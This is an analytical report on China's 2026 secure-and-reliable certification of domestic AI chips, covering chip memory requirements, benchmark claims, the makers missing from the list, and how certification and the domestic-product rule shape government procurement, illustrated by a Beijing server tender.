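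One user's experience supports this. A technical specialist at a local state-owned computing company tested inference on the Ascend 910B, Alibaba's PPU and a chip from Baidu's Kunlunxin, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸AI晶片出貨大爆發 華為、百度領軍 逾九家數量超過1萬顆* (2026). The specialist said the Alibaba and Kunlunxin chips produced more output per second than Nvidia's H20 on models that engineers had already adapted, including DeepSeek-R1, but did not say the same of the Ascend. Adapting other models to Chinese chips was slow and difficult, while developers could get most models running on Nvidia's chips quickly. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, also considers it costly to move models between chips, according to Global Times' *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (2026).

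The gap is narrowing for new Chinese models. When SenseTime released SenseNova Loop-9B on 17 November 2026, more than ten Chinese chipmakers supported it the same day. Global Times names seven, including five with chips on the May list: Biren, Huawei, Hygon, MetaX and Moore Threads. First-day support means the model runs, but engineers still have to tune it for each chip. Even so, an agency that wants to run a popular Chinese model now has a much easier job than a laboratory with ten years of its own CUDA code. State-linked buyers are probably more often in the agency's position, so the CUDA problem may hold them back less than it holds back the commercial market.

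### How many chips a model needs

A chip can use a model only if the parameters are in memory, so memory sets a minimum number of chips. If a model has *P* parameters, each stored in *b* bytes, and each chip has *M* bytes of memory, then the minimum is

*N* = *P* × *b* ÷ *M*, rounded up.

The formula works only for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, or for models the buyer has trained itself. Qwen3.8-27B, an Alibaba model, has 27 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model, has 671 billion. At 8 bits, each parameter takes one byte, so the two models need 27GB and 671GB. DeepSeek-R1 therefore needs five M890 chips (671 ÷ 144 = 4.7, rounded up). At 16 bits, both models need twice the memory, and DeepSeek-R1 needs ten chips.

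| Chip and memory | Qwen3.8-27B, 8 bits | DeepSeek-R1, 8 bits | DeepSeek-R1, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910, 2019 version (32GB) | 1 | 21 | 42 |
| Ascend 910B (64GB) | 1 | 11 | 21 |
| Ascend 910C (128GB) | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| PH100, if it is the S5000's chip (80GB) | 1 | 9 | 17 |
| Zhenwu M890 (144GB) | 1 | 5 | 10 |

The name "Ascend 910" could refer to any of the versions in the first three rows, and a buyer would need 6, 11 or 21 chips for the same model depending on the version.

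DeepSeek published R1 mainly in FP8, an 8-bit format that the M890 supports directly but the Ascend 910 series does not. Users of the 910 series have to either convert the model to another 8-bit format, which takes some care to do accurately, or expand it to 16 bits, which doubles the memory it needs.

Real systems need more chips than this, first of all because the parameters are not the only thing in memory. 中关村在线 puts the 8-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B at 27 to 30GB in use, so the calculated 27GB is the very bottom of the range. The model also has to keep notes on the text it is working with, which engineers call the key-value cache. For each word fragment, or token, a standard language model stores two lists of numbers in every layer. Suppose that a model has 64 layers, that each list has 1,024 numbers, and that each number takes two bytes. One token then takes

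2 × 64 × 1,024 × 2 = 262,144 bytes,

or about a quarter of a megabyte. A document of 32,000 tokens takes 8.4GB. That is already too much for a 32GB chip with 27GB of parameters on it, and ten people with ten such documents would need 84GB. Newer models often use designs that store much less, but the cache still grows with every user and every page.

Speed is another reason to split a model across chips. To produce each token, a chip has to read the parameters it uses from memory. A 27-billion-parameter model at 8 bits takes up 27GB, which an Ascend 910C with a bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes per second can read at most 119 times a second. A single conversation is therefore limited to 119 tokens per second, however quickly the chip multiplies, unless the system uses a technique that guesses several tokens at once. If two chips each hold half of the model, they can read their halves at the same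 time, but they then have to exchange results over the connection between them.

Servers also come in fixed sizes. Inspur's two models for the certified chips hold eight modules or 16 cards. Huawei's installation instructions for DeepSeek-R1 require at least two servers of eight 64GB chips for the 8-bit version and at least four for the 16-bit version. That is 16 and 32 chips, compared with calculated minimums of 11 and 21.

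Alibaba's largest M890 system joins 64 chips with a total of 9,216GB of memory. It runs Kimi K3, a model with more than two trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. At 8 bits per parameter, the model would fit on about 14 chips, leaving the rest of the memory for many users and long documents. 钟 also repeats Alibaba's claim that the system can run models of up to ten trillion parameters. Such a model would need 10,000GB at 8 bits, more than the system has, so the claim can only be true with fewer bits per parameter. The M890 supports a 4-bit format, which would cut the requirement to a little over 5,000GB.

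Training takes far more memory than inference. One common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, because it stores error calculations and running averages as well as the parameter itself. Qwen3.8-27B would take 432GB, or three M890s instead of one, before counting the training text. DeepSeek-R1 would take 75 M890s. Most organisations would use many more than the minimum to finish in a reasonable time.

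### The November 2026 test of ten chips

In November 2026 Beijing Electronic Digital and Intelligence (北电数智) published the results of a test that should have helped buyers choose between domestic chips. It ran ten Chinese AI chips from eight makers through seven kinds of inference work, including reading documents, live conversation and jobs that combine several tasks. The fullest account is a promotional article on 中金在线, *从“能用”到“好用”，北电数智蹚出国产异构算力产业化新路* (2026). Another article on the same site names two of the makers, T-Head and Iluvatar CoreX, which both have chips on the May list.

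The testers varied the number of simultaneous requests and measured how long users waited for a response, how much text the system produced in total, and whether the service stayed stable. A chip that handles many requests together gets more work done, but each user may wait longer. A single-user test or a comparison of teraflops would miss this tradeoff.

In the published results, no chip came first in everything. Some were better at long documents, others responded faster in conversation, and the newer generation was clearly better than the older one. The company also concluded that performance depends heavily on how well engineers fit the model and its settings to the chip, which agrees with what users report about software. But the articles give no scores for individual chips and do not identify which chip was good at what. They also leave out the models, the number formats and the number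 of chips in each system, all of which could change the ranking. They do not mention whether the tested versions were the certified ones.

Total output reportedly rose by more than 30 per cent, and the wait for the first token fell by about half. A third article, in 中金在线, attributes both gains to the company's own software running on new domestic equipment. Without a description of the starting point, readers cannot tell how much came from the software and how much from the newer hardware, so the figures do not show how much Chinese chips have improved.

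The company has a commercial interest in the message that Chinese chips now work well. It belongs to Beijing Electronics Holding, a group owned by the city, and operates the Beijing Digital Economy Computing Centre, which sells computing services. In January 2024 it took on a project for the city's economy and information technology bureau to build a platform for testing and improving Chinese chips. It has since put more than ten kinds of chip into one shared cluster. Its software hides the differences between them, and the company says that this has cut the time to connect a new chip from months to weeks. A test result showing that every chip has its own strengths helps the company market access to a mixture of them.

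The chipmakers also took part in the test, and they might have been less willing if the organiser had planned to publish a ranking. None of this makes the findings false, and the general ones are quite believable. The company says it wants a common standard that lets others compare chips and repeat the measurements. To provide that, it would have to publish each score with the model, number format, chip count and software version used.

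## The companies left off the list, and the September 2026 additions

Three well-known Chinese chipmakers had nothing on the May list: Cambricon, Baidu's chip company Kunlunxin, and Enflame, a Shanghai company whose main internet customer is Tencent. Figures from the market researcher IDC, reported in 聯合新聞網's *對標輝達H20！百度崑崙芯首度展示全國產AI晶片M100*, put Cambricon and Kunlunxin joint third among Chinese makers in 2025. Each shipped about 116,000 AI cards, behind Huawei with 812,000 and Alibaba's T-Head with 265,000. Enflame sold 66,000, according to its April reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's questions about its planned listing, *申请文件的审核问询函之回复报告* (2026). Together the three companies accounted for about 18 per cent of the 1.65 million cards that Chinese makers shipped that year.

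Cambricon's absence attracted the most attention. UDN calls it the leader among China's listed AI chip companies and says its shares were the most expensive on the mainland market in August 2025. Kunlunxin got a chip onto the list in September 2026, but Cambricon and Enflame did not.

### Why they might have been missing

The three companies may not have applied, may have applied too late, or may have failed. They may also sell mainly to internet companies that don't ask for a certificate, and a company with few government customers is less likely to apply. The reason may differ for each company.

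The only insider account comes from the anonymous person who told the South China Morning Post that applying is voluntary. In the version that World Trade Scanner preserves, the person explained that different chips have different market positions, and added that companies not on the list could lose business in some purchases with Xinchuang requirements. The newspaper described its source as familiar with the matter, but did not say whether they worked for a chipmaker, a testing centre or someone else. The remarks were general and do not establish that Cambricon or any other company chose not to apply. Cambricon and Kunlunxin did not immediately answer the newspaper's questions, and UDN had no specific response from any of the three when it went to press.

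Timing is the best explanation for Kunlunxin's absence from the May list. If the centres used their full 90 working days for both rounds, they began assessing the May chips around the middle of January 2026 and the September chips around the middle of May. The Kunlunxin chip that passed in September was the M100. Baidu announced it in November 2025, but Kunlunxin first displayed a physical chip in July 2026, so the M100 may well not have been ready for assessment in January.

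But the centres can assess a chip before its maker launches it. Alibaba presented the Zhenwu M890 only six days before it passed. Timing also doesn't explain why Kunlunxin's older P800 is missing, since it came out in 2024 and was already shipping in large numbers. Either Kunlunxin never submitted the P800 or it did not pass.

Enflame was also between products. In April it told the exchange that it was about to begin mass production of its fourth-generation card, the L600, which handles both training and inference. It would have made sense to wait and submit the L600 rather than the older S60 inference card. But the September notice did not include the L600 either, so Enflame had not yet applied or had not yet passed.

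Failure is the hardest explanation to test, because the centres publish only the passes. The M100 probably did not fail in the spring, because Kunlunxin would then have had to fix the problem and complete a second assessment in less than four months. Reliance on foreign suppliers is a possible reason for Enflame to have failed. In its reply, the company acknowledges that it depends partly on them for some key materials and services, and that export controls or shortages could restrict its purchases. It adds that its main product at the time faced no such restriction, and that it was building up stocks and developing alternatives with Chinese suppliers.

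An assessment of continued supply would presumably examine that dependence, but the dependence alone probably did not disqualify a company. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that a teardown of Huawei Ascend 910C samples found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. The Ascend 910 still passed in May, although the certificate may refer to another version. There is no direct evidence that any of the three omitted companies failed the assessment.

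### Who buys the missing chips

Enflame's reply contains the best evidence for the remaining explanation, that the absent companies depend less on state-linked buyers. It compares Chinese companies' main AI chip customers at the end of 2025. Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Iluvatar CoreX, all on the May list, sold mainly to customers outside the internet industry. Cambricon and Enflame, which were not on the list, sold to both internet companies and other customers.

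The comparison covers only six Chinese companies. Enflame left out Huawei, T-Head and Kunlunxin because they were not publicly listed, and Hygon because it does not report its AI chip business separately. Enflame was also trying to persuade the stock exchange that its large internet customer gave it an advantage over its rivals, so it had a reason to emphasize the difference between itself and them.

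Two of the companies it left out don't fit the pattern. T-Head belongs to an internet company and had two chips on the May list. Kunlunxin had none, but its P800 had already won business from state-linked buyers. 聯合新聞網 mentions winning bids for computing projects at China Merchants Bank and China Mobile, and installations at the State Grid and in Fujian's government. Those sales show that a chip could enter state-linked systems without being on this list.

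The same filing groups Chinese AI chips by design, and this grouping matches the May list almost as closely. It counts six domestic makers of general graphics processors, all of which passed: Hygon, T-Head, Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Iluvatar. Of the four companies it counts as the main makers of specialised AI chips, Huawei passed, but Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Enflame did not.

The assessment probably does not favour graphics processors, since both chips that passed in September are specialised. The pattern more likely reflects which customers the makers had in mind. Enflame argues that specialised chips suit the inference work of large internet companies because they can produce each token more cheaply and with less power. Companies that designed their chips for those customers would have had less need of a certificate. With only ten makers, though, the pattern could also be a coincidence.

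Enflame cites an estimate from the consultancy China Insights that internet companies bought 200.6 billion yuan of AI cards in China in 2025, or 53 per cent of the market. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent dominated this spending. They have their own engineers, buy cards or modules directly and test them on their own services. Once a supplier has adapted its chips to one of these companies' systems, switching is expensive for both sides.

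Telecoms carriers, public bodies and other industries accounted for the other 47 per cent. They tend to buy by tender, project by project, and want a complete system installed for them. Enflame told the exchange that carriers, government, finance, energy and large state companies have a firm need for Xinchuang replacements. It had taken part in several data-centre projects under the state's "East Data, West Computing" programme, which moves computing work to inland regions, and was filling orders destined for major carriers.

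A certificate would have been of some use to Enflame, which had customers in the market where a listing matters most and told investors that this market would grow. But the filing suggests that missing the first round mattered less to Enflame than it would have to a company that depended on government projects. Enflame's biggest deployments were at Tencent, and it was negotiating or testing with several other internet companies.

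There is less evidence about Cambricon, and it is partly contradictory. Enflame's comparison lists it as having both kinds of customer. But according to the headline of 第一财经's *寒武纪再创新高，否认向互联网厂商大量供货* (2026), from 18 June, Cambricon denies supplying internet companies in bulk. If that is literally true, the internet explanation is much weaker. The article's summary quotes a narrower statement, in which a company representative told investors to rely on official information and said that Cambricon had not recently hosted any internal exchange meetings. This sounds more like a denial of a rumour about a private briefing than a description of who buys its chips.

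Cambricon also had a large market outside state procurement. Tom's Hardware reported a target of 500,000 AI chips for 2026, more than four times IDC's figure for its 2025 shipments. JPMorgan said in April that factory capacity was a key bottleneck for Chinese AI chips. If capacity limited Cambricon's sales, a certificate would mostly have changed who received its chips, at least in the short run. The most likely explanation for its absence seems to be that it chose not to apply, but this is a judgement based on its incentives, and Cambricon has not confirmed it.

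### The September notice

The testing centres published notice No. 3 on 20 September 2026, according to a company announcement in 中华网's *银河麒麟高级服务器操作系统V11 SP1通过安全可靠测评II级评定* (2026) about a Kylin operating system that received Level II. The notice was much broader than the one in May. 卢 (2026), in *国测2026年第3号公告重磅发布*, reported the next day that it covered CPUs, AI chips, printer controller chips, operating systems and databases.

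The following table gives the results that these reports name.

| Type | Product | Maker | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip | Ascend 950 | Huawei | II |
| AI chip | M100 | Kunlunxin | I |
| CPU | Kunpeng 950 | Huawei | III |
| CPU | 3A6000(C) | Loongson | III |
| CPU | 3C3000 | Loongson | III |
| CPU | KH-50000 | Zhaoxin | II |
| CPU | C86-4G/H | Hygon | II |
| CPU | H8100 | CETC Shentai | II |
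| CPU | Kirin 9001X | Huawei | II |
| Operating system | Kylin Advanced Server V11 SP1 | KylinSoft | II |
| Centralised database | Xihe V1.0 | Yijing Shutong | I |
| Centralised database | NetrixDB V3.0 | Huawei Cloud | I |
| Centralised database | TDSQL V10.3 | Tencent Cloud | I |

The levels of the two AI chips come from 陶's commentary for IT168. They are probably right, because 卢 independently confirms that the notice had results for AI chips, and the Level II that 陶 gives for the KH-50000 matches Zhaoxin's announcement, published by 美通社. On 23 October, 陶 was still discussing No. 3 as the newest notice.

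The AI chip category dates from May, as both UDN and MLex's summary of the official statement show, but 陶 treats it as new and as the most important signal about AI chips in the September results. The new development in September was a Level II result for one AI chip.

陶 also writes that the Ascend 950's Level II grade allows its use in sensitive work, such as risk control at banks and AI models for government, and that Kunlunxin's Level I grade shows the company still concentrates on the general computing market. Public accounts of the assessment do not tie either level to particular uses. The claim about Kunlunxin is also hard to reconcile with the P800s already installed at the State Grid and in Fujian's government.

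The two new AI chips are quite different products. Huawei announced the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same processor die but different memory. The 950PR, with 128GB, is for recommendation systems and the first stage of inference, when a model reads the user's input. The 950DT, with 144GB and much faster memory, is for training and for producing the output. Both support FP8 directly, unlike the Ascend 910 series. The name "Ascend 950" does not distinguish the two versions, so a buyer would again have to ask which one the certificate covers.

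The M100 is for inference, although it appears in the category for "training and inference" chips. 聯合新聞網 compares it with Nvidia's H20 and says it has slightly less high-bandwidth memory, which would put it a little under 96GB. Kunlunxin released no official specifications when it exhibited the chip in July. The company plans a larger chip for training and inference, the M300, for early 2027.

### Does a higher level mean more of the chip is Chinese?

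The centres have not explained why the Ascend 950 received a higher level than the nine chips certified in May. The levels may reflect how much of a chip is designed and made in China. According to 陶, V4.0 checks whether the key steps of design, development and production take place in China, at least for the highest grade.

Huawei's own chips fit this idea. The 910C samples in the teardown contained foreign dies and foreign memory. In September 2025, Huawei's rotating chairman Xu Zhijun said the 950 would use high-bandwidth memory that the company had developed itself. That would significantly reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers, because memory had been one of the hardest parts of an AI chip to replace. Huawei did not name the factories. SMIC very probably makes the processor, since Huawei cannot use TSMC, but it is less clear who makes the memory.

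Kunlunxin's M100 received only Level I, although 聯合新聞網 reports that the company built it on an entirely Chinese supply chain. The M100 and the Ascend 950 went through the same round, so a change of guide between May and September cannot explain why their levels differ. MetaX's C600, promoted in similar terms, very probably received Level I too. Both supply-chain claims come from promotion or press coverage, and a chip with a "domestic supply chain" can still depend on foreign design software, licensed circuits or factory equipment. But if the claims are broadly right, domestic production is not enough for Level II.

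Some CPUs reached Level III, so they offer another test. According to TechInsights' *Loongson 3A6000 CPU Advanced CMOS Process Analysis*, SMIC probably made the ordinary Loongson 3A6000 on its 12-nanometre process, which would already put the main manufacturing step in China. The chip that received Level III has a slightly different name, 3A6000(C).

Loongson's *审核中心意见落实函之回复报告* (2026), an October filing with the Shanghai Stock Exchange, may explain the extra letter. It describes moving production from a foreign factory to a standard line in China, and then to what Loongson calls a "high-autonomy" line there, which probably uses more Chinese equipment and materials. One result was a high-autonomy version of the 3A6000. Loongson says that this supply-chain work and the addition of new functions spread its engineers thin and delayed development.

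If "(C)" marks the high-autonomy version, Level III may depend on who controls the production line as well as where it is. This link is a guess based on the name and the timing, and Huawei's Kunpeng 950, which received Level III, complicates it. The Kunpeng is a new high-end server processor, so it very likely needs a more advanced process than the 3A6000, and Chinese factories rely more on foreign equipment for more advanced processes.

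The Kunpeng also shows that a chip with a foreign instruction set can get the top grade. 聯合新聞網's *華為「鯤鵬950」處理器將商用 「鯤鵬960 」2028年第1季上市* describes it as a processor that Huawei developed itself on the architecture of Arm, a British company. Loongson, which uses its own instruction set, has the same grade. If the centres graded chips simply by the national origin of every component and design, the two would probably have different grades.

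Differences between the makers may explain more of the gap between the Ascend 950 and the M100. The assessment covers the maker as well as the product, and Huawei shipped seven times as many AI cards as Kunlunxin in 2025. Huawei also designs its own CPUs, servers and networking equipment. If the centres did limit every AI chip to Level I in May, the Ascend 950's advantage over the first nine might have little to do with the chips themselves. That limit would not explain the M100's lower grade, though.

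Domestic production therefore probably helps a chip reach a higher level, and may be necessary, but it does not seem to be enough. A second assessment of the MXC600 under V4.0 could help explain its Level I grade in May. If the chip rose to Level II without any changes, the first round's rules would seem to explain the earlier grade. If it received Level I again, the explanation would more likely lie with the chip or its maker.

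### Cambricon and Enflame after September

Kunlunxin's certification left Cambricon and Enflame as the two prominent companies missing from the list. It also made their absence a little harder to explain by the newness of the category, although companies probably had to apply for the September round before they saw the May results. The next round will be more revealing, because both companies will have been able to apply knowing who was already on the list.

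Cambricon can probably wait longer. It was on the industry ministry's separate list in December 2025, and its third-quarter revenue was about double the figure a year earlier, according to IT之家's *寒武纪陈天石回应明年芯片出货超百万颗传闻* (2026). Its absence from the procurement list did not prevent rapid growth, though it may have lost individual tenders that never became public.

Enflame is in a weaker position, having lost 1.16 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 990 million. It described a shortage of money as one of the main limits on its development. It told the exchange that an unnamed "Company A" has an absolutely dominant position in the market outside the internet industry, and that Enflame belongs to a second tier with other Chinese makers. Several of those rivals now have a certificate that Enflame lacks. The filing cites a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that computing investment by the three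 big telecoms carriers and the main state companies will rise from $33 billion in 2025 to $66 billion in 2028. If those buyers start to insist on chips on the list, Enflame will need either a certificate or more customers like Tencent.

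## How a place on the list affects a state purchase

A Chinese government office that wants AI servers first obtains a budget and writes its requirements. It then invites bids, rejects those that miss a mandatory condition, scores the rest, signs a contract and inspects the goods. The secure-and-reliable list matters most when the office writes its requirements, because an office that requires listed products excludes all others before comparing prices. The Ministry of Finance has told a large group of public bodies to require listed CPUs and operating systems. Its 2023 standard for servers does not explicitly require listed AI chips, so the list's effect on AI purchases depends much more on whether buyers choose to require them.

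### The 2023 standards for computers, servers and operating systems

The ministry issued its standards in December 2023, the same month as the first list. Each standard is a long table of requirements. An asterisk marks those a buyer must include, and a separate column shows which ones the buyer may use to award points.

The operating system standard, *操作系统政府采购需求标准（2023年版）* (2023), is the clearest about who has to use the list. Under it, an operating system must meet the requirements of the secure-and-reliable assessment, and buyers can look up the results on the two testing centres' websites. A footnote names the bodies that must make this demand:

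- Party and government offices at township level and above
- public institutions directly under Party committees and governments
- public institutions under a department that provide support to government offices

Townships are the lowest tier of government, so the first group covers almost the whole state administration. The third group includes a ministry's computer centre but probably not a public university or hospital, which serves students or patients rather than an office. The consultation draft from August 2023, *操作系统政府采购需求标准（征求意见稿）*, had the same requirement but apparently lacked the footnote, so the ministry may have decided to define who was bound only after the consultation.

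The requirement is pass or fail, and a buyer may not award points for it, so a certificate makes an operating system eligible but gives it no scoring advantage. The requirement also does not specify a level, and the testing centres did not introduce levels for CPUs until May 2024. A Level I product therefore satisfies it as well as a Level III product does, unless the buyer adds its own condition.

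The Financial Times reported in March 2024 that the new standards put a similar duty on government and Party bodies buying desktop and laptop computers, covering both processors and operating systems. The newspaper expected the rules to push out Intel, AMD and Microsoft's Windows. All the CPUs on the list are Chinese, so the requirement effectively bans these buyers from choosing American processors, without naming them.

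### Whether AI chips fall under the same duty

The server standard is slightly more ambiguous. *北京市政务云算扩容项目智能算力购置部分* (2026), a tender from the Beijing Big Data Centre, which runs data systems for the city government, reproduces the standard's requirements. One mandatory row requires "CPU, operating system and other key components" to meet the assessment's requirements. The Chinese word translated as "and other", *deng*, can either leave a list open or close it.

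If the list of key components is open, an AI chip is a strong candidate, because it does most of the computation in an AI server and usually accounts for most of the price. But the ministry wrote the sentence in 2023, more than two years before the testing centres assessed any AI chips. The standard also has a separate row for "AI computing units", which covers number formats and abilities such as recognising text and analysing video. That row does not mention the assessment and is not mandatory. The narrower reading, in which only the CPU and operating system need a certificate, is therefore more natural, though a cautious official could defend the wider one.

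The ministry could settle this by adding a few words to either row. It could also issue a separate rule, and some rules for sensitive systems are not public. Without such an instruction, a buyer may still demand a listed AI chip. The 2023 draft for operating systems allowed buyers to add their own requirements as long as these did not exceed their actual needs. An office that handles confidential documents could easily show that it needs a certified chip, though a weather bureau might find this harder.

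State offices could start requiring listed AI chips well before any law does. A certificate protects the official who chose the chip, so cautious offices have a reason to copy the CPU requirement into their AI tenders.

Analysts quoted by Sing Tao Headline the day after the May announcement predicted that government and corporate buyers of AI computing would very probably require chips to be listed, but they cited no rule requiring this. They described the certificate as a compliance endorsement for chips that replace Nvidia's. Their prediction is plausible because buyers already made the same change with CPUs, although in that case the Ministry of Finance told them to.

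A strict condition can also make a purchase fail. Under the Beijing tender's rules, the buyer has to abandon the purchase if fewer than three qualified suppliers remain, and bidders who offer the same brand of core product count as one. If an office demanded a listed chip with unusually large memory, only one or two chips might qualify. The office could still get three bids if several server makers used the same chip, because the core product is the server, not the chip inside it.

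### A Beijing purchase from budget to acceptance

The Beijing tender shows how this works in a real purchase. The city published it on 14 July 2026, seven weeks after the first AI chips entered the list, with bids due by 4 August. The Big Data Centre is a public institution that supports the city government, so it very probably has to require listed CPUs and operating systems.

The centre had a budget of 27.46 million yuan for 20 AI servers and a network switch, and it set a price ceiling for each part. It wanted at least 40 petaflops of computing power at FP16 to run large models for government services.

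| Item | Number | Ceiling in yuan | Main mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU server 1 | 16 | 17.28 million | 512GB of high-bandwidth memory; a CPU with a reduced instruction set |
| GPU server 2 | 4 | 8.04 million | A CPU with a complex instruction set, such as x86 |
| Network switch | 1 | 2.14 million | None specific to the switch |

The price ceilings work out to 1.08 million yuan per server of the first type and 2.01 million per server of the second. Each server had to reach at least 1.96 petaflops. Twenty servers at that speed would provide only 39.2 petaflops, which is below the overall target, so a bidder had to exceed the minimum on at least one server.

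Each bidder had to submit a screenshot of the notice showing that its CPU had passed the secure-and-reliable assessment, or its bid was invalid. The centre did not require this for the AI chips. Bidders also listed their servers' components on a form that was not scored, and even that had columns for the operating system and the CPU but none for the AI chip.

For the 16 smaller servers, bidders could earn two points from the centre with a certificate showing that the AI chip met China's commercial cryptography requirements. Bidders without one could still compete. The finished system also had to pass three wider reviews: the third grade of China's cybersecurity protection scheme, an assessment of its use of cryptography, and the cyberspace regulator's security assessment for cloud services. An AI chip could therefore enter a government system without its own listing, provided the whole system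 passed these reviews.

**Scoring.** Each remaining bid could earn up to 100 points: 30 for price, 34 for 17 technical items worth two points each, and 36 for past contracts, staff qualifications and the bidder's plans. The technical items rewarded measured performance on particular models. For one item, a bidder had to show that a single larger server could handle at least 85 simultaneous requests to a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with an average of no more than 60 milliseconds between tokens. CUDA compatibility earned two points for the larger servers.

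Software may have narrowed the choice more than certification did. The centre had already bought a management platform for its AI hardware and a version of Bailian, Alibaba's platform for running models. A listed chip that didn't work with this software would have been useless to the centre. Every bidder had to promise that its servers would work with both platforms, and a good plan for connecting them was worth up to eight points.

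The contract gave the winner one month to deliver and three months to finish installation. The city would pay 30 per cent after signing, 35 per cent after a quality check, 10 per cent after an initial acceptance and the rest after the final accounts.

Inspection had five stages. On delivery, staff would check the models, specifications and quantities, which is the natural point to confirm that the CPU matches the one in the screenshot. They would then switch the machines on for the quality check, hold an expert review of the installed system, run it for a trial period and carry out a final acceptance. Beijing wanted proof for the CPU before it would consider a bid, whereas the Ministry of Finance's draft for operating systems in principle let suppliers bid on a promise alone. Under that draft, the buyer would check the product on delivery and order an outside test if necessary.

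The supplier also had to promise a stable supply of parts throughout the product's service life and warn the customer of any supply risk. The testing centres already examine continued supply when they assess a CPU, but this promise also covers the AI chips. For an unlisted chip, the promise would be the buyer's main protection if a foundry or memory maker cut off the supplier.

One bidder, the cloud company 首信云技术有限公司 (2026), offered HuaKun's AT3500 G3 for the first type of server and H3C's UniServer R4930 G7 for the second, with a Huawei switch. It did not name the AI chips in its declaration. The first server very probably contains Huawei chips, because HuaKun builds servers around Huawei processors and the required 512GB equals the memory of eight 64GB Ascend 910Bs. If so, the bid would have given Beijing chips that were probably on the list, although Beijing had not asked for listed chips.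 Sales of listed chips to the government are therefore weak evidence that the list caused those sales.

The same tender would have allowed a server with an unlisted AI chip, such as Kunlunxin's P800, if the server met the other conditions. But one tender cannot show a national practice, and a ministry with more sensitive data may well be stricter than Beijing's data centre. A series of public tenders that required a certificate for the AI chip itself would be much better evidence that this requirement was becoming customary.

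### The domestic-product rule

The Beijing tender also applied the domestic-product rule, which is separate from the list. The rule, State Council General Office Notice 34 of 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines which goods count as domestic in government procurement and gives them a price advantage. The rule and the list have different criteria, so a product can satisfy one without the other.

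| | Secure-and-reliable list | Domestic-product rule |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | A component such as a chip or operating system, and its maker | The product on offer, such as a complete server |
| Main test | Core technology, security and continued development | Production in China |
| Proof | A notice from the two testing centres | The supplier's own declaration |
| Effect on a bid | Can exclude it, if the buyer requires a listing | Cuts the price used for scoring by 20 per cent |

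A ministry can't buy a server built around Intel processors, even if it was assembled in a Chinese factory and counts as domestic, because Intel's CPUs are not on the list. A server assembled abroad would be an import even if it contained a listed Chinese chip.

The price advantage applies when domestic and foreign products compete for the same contract. Suppose that one supplier offers a domestic server for 120 and another offers a foreign one for 100. The buyer takes 20 per cent off the domestic price for scoring purposes, which gives 120 × 0.8 = 96. The domestic server now counts as the cheaper of the two, although the buyer will still pay 120 for it. If *D* is the domestic price and *F* the foreign one, they tie when

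0.8 × *D* = *F*, or *D* = 1.25 × *F*.

A domestic product can therefore cost up to 25 per cent more than a foreign one before it loses its price advantage. A domestic bid of 25 million yuan, for example, would rank equal on price with a foreign bid of 20 million.

If the buyer takes the cheapest acceptable bid, the deduction determines who wins the contract in this example. Many buyers also score quality. Under Beijing's formula, the bid with the lowest evaluated price earns all 30 points for price, and any other bid earns 30 times that lowest price divided by its own evaluated price. The next table applies the formula to the same two bids.

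| | Domestic bid of 120 | Foreign bid of 100 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the deduction | 25 points | 30 points | Foreign bid leads by 5 |
| With the deduction | 30 points | 28.8 points | Domestic bid leads by 1.2 |

The deduction gives the domestic server a large advantage of 6.2 points out of 100, about as much as three of Beijing's technical items are worth. A foreign server that was clearly better on the technical tests could still win.

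When a package includes several products, the whole bid gets the deduction if domestic products account for at least 80 per cent of the total product cost. Otherwise, the deduction applies only to the domestic products. If Beijing's price ceilings roughly reflect cost, a bidder with Chinese servers and a foreign switch would pass the test, because the switch accounts for only 8 per cent of the budget. The four larger servers account for 29 per cent, so the bidder would fail if those were foreign.

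The deduction could hardly have mattered in Beijing, because the city refused all imported products and no bidder gains an advantage from being domestic when every bid is. It matters more where a buyer accepts foreign goods, which is supposed to be the exception under China's procurement law.

### What suppliers declare

To claim the deduction, a supplier signs a standard form that gives the factory's name and address. The form also has spaces for the minimum share of the product's component costs that must come from parts made in China, for key components, and for key production steps. The state must set these requirements for each kind of product, and suppliers may leave the spaces blank until it does, according to notes on the form.

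首信云's declaration of 2 August 2026 has the placeholder "specified proportion" for each product where a percentage should eventually go. The company stated that domestic products made up 100 per cent of the package's cost, but that figure rests on the current definition. A server full of foreign components could in principle count towards it if a Chinese factory had assembled it.

Two other declarations have the same gap. 河南普实电子科技有限公司 (2026), an electronics supplier in Henan province, left the placeholder unchanged for ASUS desktop computers in July. 上海市大数据股份有限公司 (2026), a Shanghai data company, did the same in August for a Kylin operating system and a database. It is unclear what a component share would mean for software.

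The addresses are not much more informative. According to 首信云's form, HuaKun's factory is a set of numbered units on the 24th floor of a building in Chengdu, and Huawei's is its headquarters office building in Shenzhen. The Henan supplier gave a Taipei address as the factory for its ASUS computers, and still declared them domestic. Suppliers are probably following the form's notes, which call for the name and address on the factory's business licence. These addresses are probably registered offices, and the production lines may well be on the mainland. But a buyer can't confirm that from the declaration, even though its main purpose is to establish where the product comes from.

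The form has some value because a supplier accepts legal responsibility for false statements. The test will also become harder to pass once the state sets minimum shares. For now, the domestic-product rule depends little on the origin of the chip inside a server, but it would begin to overlap partly with the list if the state required Chinese AI chips or memory as key components.

### Buyers who still specify Nvidia-class chips

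Some public buyers have written requirements that favour chips outside the list. In August 2026, Henan Normal University published a tender for a server to develop AI models for drug research, part of a project with a 3.38 million yuan budget (河南师范大学, 2026). The server had to have x86 processors and eight GPUs, each with at least 141GB of memory and 4.8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Those memory figures are the specifications of Nvidia's H200.

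The university refused imported products, which appears to contradict its other terms. Government buyers define an import as a product made outside China's customs territory that has entered through Chinese customs. If the product is the server and a Chinese factory assembled it, it can count as domestic even with foreign chips inside. This most likely explains the university's terms, although the tender does not name Nvidia and another chip with the same specifications would also qualify. A separately reported ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centres might still rule out such a server.

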